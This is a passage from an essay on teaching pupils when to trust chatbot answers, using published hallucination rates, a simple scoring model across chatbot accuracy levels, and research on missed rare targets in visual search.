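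The table shows the same calculation for four other models. The rates for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Those for Claude 4.5 Haiku come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which used an earlier version of the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Chance that a full answer is wrong |
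|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5's percentages of right and wrong answers can be calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

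The last column is the most useful to a pupil deciding whether to accept an answer on the screen. Its figures can differ greatly from the hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku had about half the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5.5, but most of Haiku's answers were wrong because its knowledge was so limited.

The 59% figure is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model got 65% of the questions right, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, it would have answered about 21% of all the questions wrongly.

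These figures do not measure how often chatbots get homework wrong, because the questions are deliberately hard and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy for leading models. Models make far fewer mistakes on other hard tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, leading models score far higher than the 65% that Artificial Analysis reports for experts with doctorates. A homework question about photosynthesis is easier than the questions in that set. AA-Omniscience also measures what a model can recall, while a pupil's chatbot may search the web before it replies.

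The rates change quickly and sometimes rise. When the test was launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. Google's rate rose from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, although Carbon also answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly. A lesson that newer models guess less would therefore also go out of date quickly.

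### How the value of scepticism changes

The same lesson can help pupils who use a poor chatbot and harm those who use a good one. In the 100-question example from the start, the chatbot was right 80 times, and the student got half of the rejected questions right by working alone. Lesson A made the student more sceptical of every answer, while lesson B made the student better at spotting wrong ones. If the chatbot gives *p* right answers out of 100, and the student accepts a share H of the right answers and F of the wrong ones, then

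correct answers = 50 + ½ × p × H − ½ × (100 − p) × F

| Chatbot's right answers out of 100 | Before any lesson (H = 90%, F = 70%) | After lesson A (H = 80%, F = 53%) | After lesson B (H = 90%, F = 40%) | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | about 57 | about 63 | 50 |
| 80 | 79 | about 77 | 82 | 80 |
| 98 | about 93 | about 89 | about 94 | 98 |

General scepticism raises the student's score by nearly two answers with the weakest chatbot but lowers it by almost five with the strongest. With the strongest chatbot, the student rejects about ten more right answers and catches only a third of an additional error. Lesson A helps only if the chatbot is right less than about 63% of the time.

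Many experiments that test lessons, including the Estonian one, make half the answers wrong so that they can measure both acceptance rates with a small number of questions. This is sensible, but a lesson that raises scores on such a test could lower them with an ordinary chatbot. To account for this, researchers can report both rates and calculate scores for several levels of chatbot accuracy, as in the table.

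The best threshold for accepting answers also changes as chatbots improve. A student who can tell right answers from wrong ones only as well as they could before any lesson would do best by accepting 65% of the weakest chatbot's right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. With the chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the best shares are 99% and 93%, and with the strongest, the student should accept practically everything. Lee and See call trust that follows such changes "temporal specificity", and a course that teaches one fixed level of suspicion can't produce it.

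With the strongest chatbot, even lesson B adds less than half a correct answer, because there are only two errors to catch. As chatbots improve, learning to spot their errors raises a pupil's average score less, and its remaining value is mostly in cases where a single error does serious harm.

These results depend on three assumptions. The calculation keeps the student's acceptance rates the same for all three chatbots, although a real student would probably come to trust a better one more. It counts every mistake equally. It also assumes that the student gets half of the questions right after rejecting the chatbot's answer, whichever chatbot they use, but if an excellent chatbot gets a question wrong, the student is likely to get it wrong too.

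The score also depends on what the student does after rejecting an answer. If they look it up in a reference book and get 95% of those questions right, lesson A raises the score from 64 to about 72 with the weakest chatbot. With the strongest, the score stays at about 98, but after the lesson the student looks up about 21 answers instead of ten and finds roughly one error.

A teacher could reply that learning matters more than the score. After lesson A, the student with the strongest chatbot tries about ten more questions alone, and working through a problem can teach them something that copying a correct solution would not. For homework, that may well justify losing five marks.

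This is a good reason to have pupils work independently, but not to make them underestimate a chatbot's accuracy. A teacher can ask pupils to answer some questions without a chatbot, or to make their own attempt first. Pupils who work alone only because they distrust the chatbot will have less reason to do so once they learn how often it is right.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The calculation may also overestimate how well pupils do with a very good chatbot, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures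 did.

Experts show the same effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

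*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that when targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one, but had not become worse at telling targets from other objects. The equivalent for a pupil reading chatbot answers would be accepting them more readily while remaining just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones (the same d'). A pupil who has checked 40 answers and found nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully.

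Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for chatbots as it is for baggage searches. Its size may differ because a person searching a suitcase knows what a knife looks like, while a false statement has no particular appearance. But the effect probably runs in the same direction. If so, pupils will catch a larger share of errors in a test where half the answers are wrong than they would at home, where errors are rarer.

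As a chatbot improves, a pupil can miss a larger share of its errors and still accept fewer of them. If a chatbot is wrong 20 times in 100 and a pupil accepts 70% of those errors, the pupil accepts 14 wrong answers. If a better chatbot is wrong only twice and the pupil misses both errors, the pupil accepts two. Accepting answers more readily is a reasonable response to a better tool for most homework, but it could be dangerous for the dose of a medicine, especially after a long run of correct answers.

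Wolfe and colleagues did find that short bursts of practice with common targets, and feedback after every decision, helped people keep a stricter threshold when they went back to rare targets without feedback. A teacher could copy this by planting errors in a few short exercises during the year. But with a chatbot that is usually right, a stricter threshold would lead pupils to reject more right answers, so it would make most sense to practise on questions where a mistake does real harm.

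### Which lessons date and which last

Schools take longer to prepare a course than AI companies take to release a new model. The Charleston district began working with AI for Education about a year before its student course started. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four new models from Google in seven weeks. Anything a course teaches about a particular model may be wrong by the time pupils hear it.

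Most of the facts that date quickly have a more general version that should last longer.

| Dates quickly | Should last longer |
|---|---|
| It can't search the web | Find out whether this reply used web pages, and whether they support what it states |
| It can't draw a map | Success or failure at one task is weak evidence about a different task |
| It invents references | Open the source and read the relevant part |
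| It is wrong 20% of the time | The error rate depends on the model and the type of question, so look for a recent figure and check what it is a percentage of |
| It fails at simple maths | Test it on a few problems whose answers you know |

Some general lessons could expire too. Teachers rightly tell pupils that a chatbot's confident tone is no evidence that it is correct. But Steyvers and colleagues showed that people judge a model's answers better when the wording matches the model's internal probabilities. If developers built chatbots that worded their answers this way, pupils would do better to pay attention to the tone.

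The advice to be most careful with rare facts should last longer, because it follows from how language models learn, but how it applies in practice is already changing. An early chatbot would usually make up an answer when asked for an obscure birthday. A model like Gemini 4 Argon, which gave no full answer to half the questions in its test, is more likely to reply "I don't know". Pupils who use such a model need to know that this is a good sign, and that switching to a chatbot that always answers may only get them a guess.

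A class could keep its own figures up to date by counting the chatbot's errors each term. If 25 pupils each check 20 answers, the class has 500, which is enough to notice a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2% (from 25 errors to about ten), but not to distinguish 2% from 1% reliably. The questions should be of the same kinds each time, because easier ones could lower the error rate even if the chatbot had not improved.

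The general lessons are more likely to stay true, but pupils may not apply them. Researchers could check this by teaching one group facts about a current chatbot and another group the general lessons, then testing both a year later with a newer model. The first group might do better initially, since specific facts are easier to act on. If it later rejected answers that the newer model gets right, its pupils would be relying on facts about a chatbot they no longer use.
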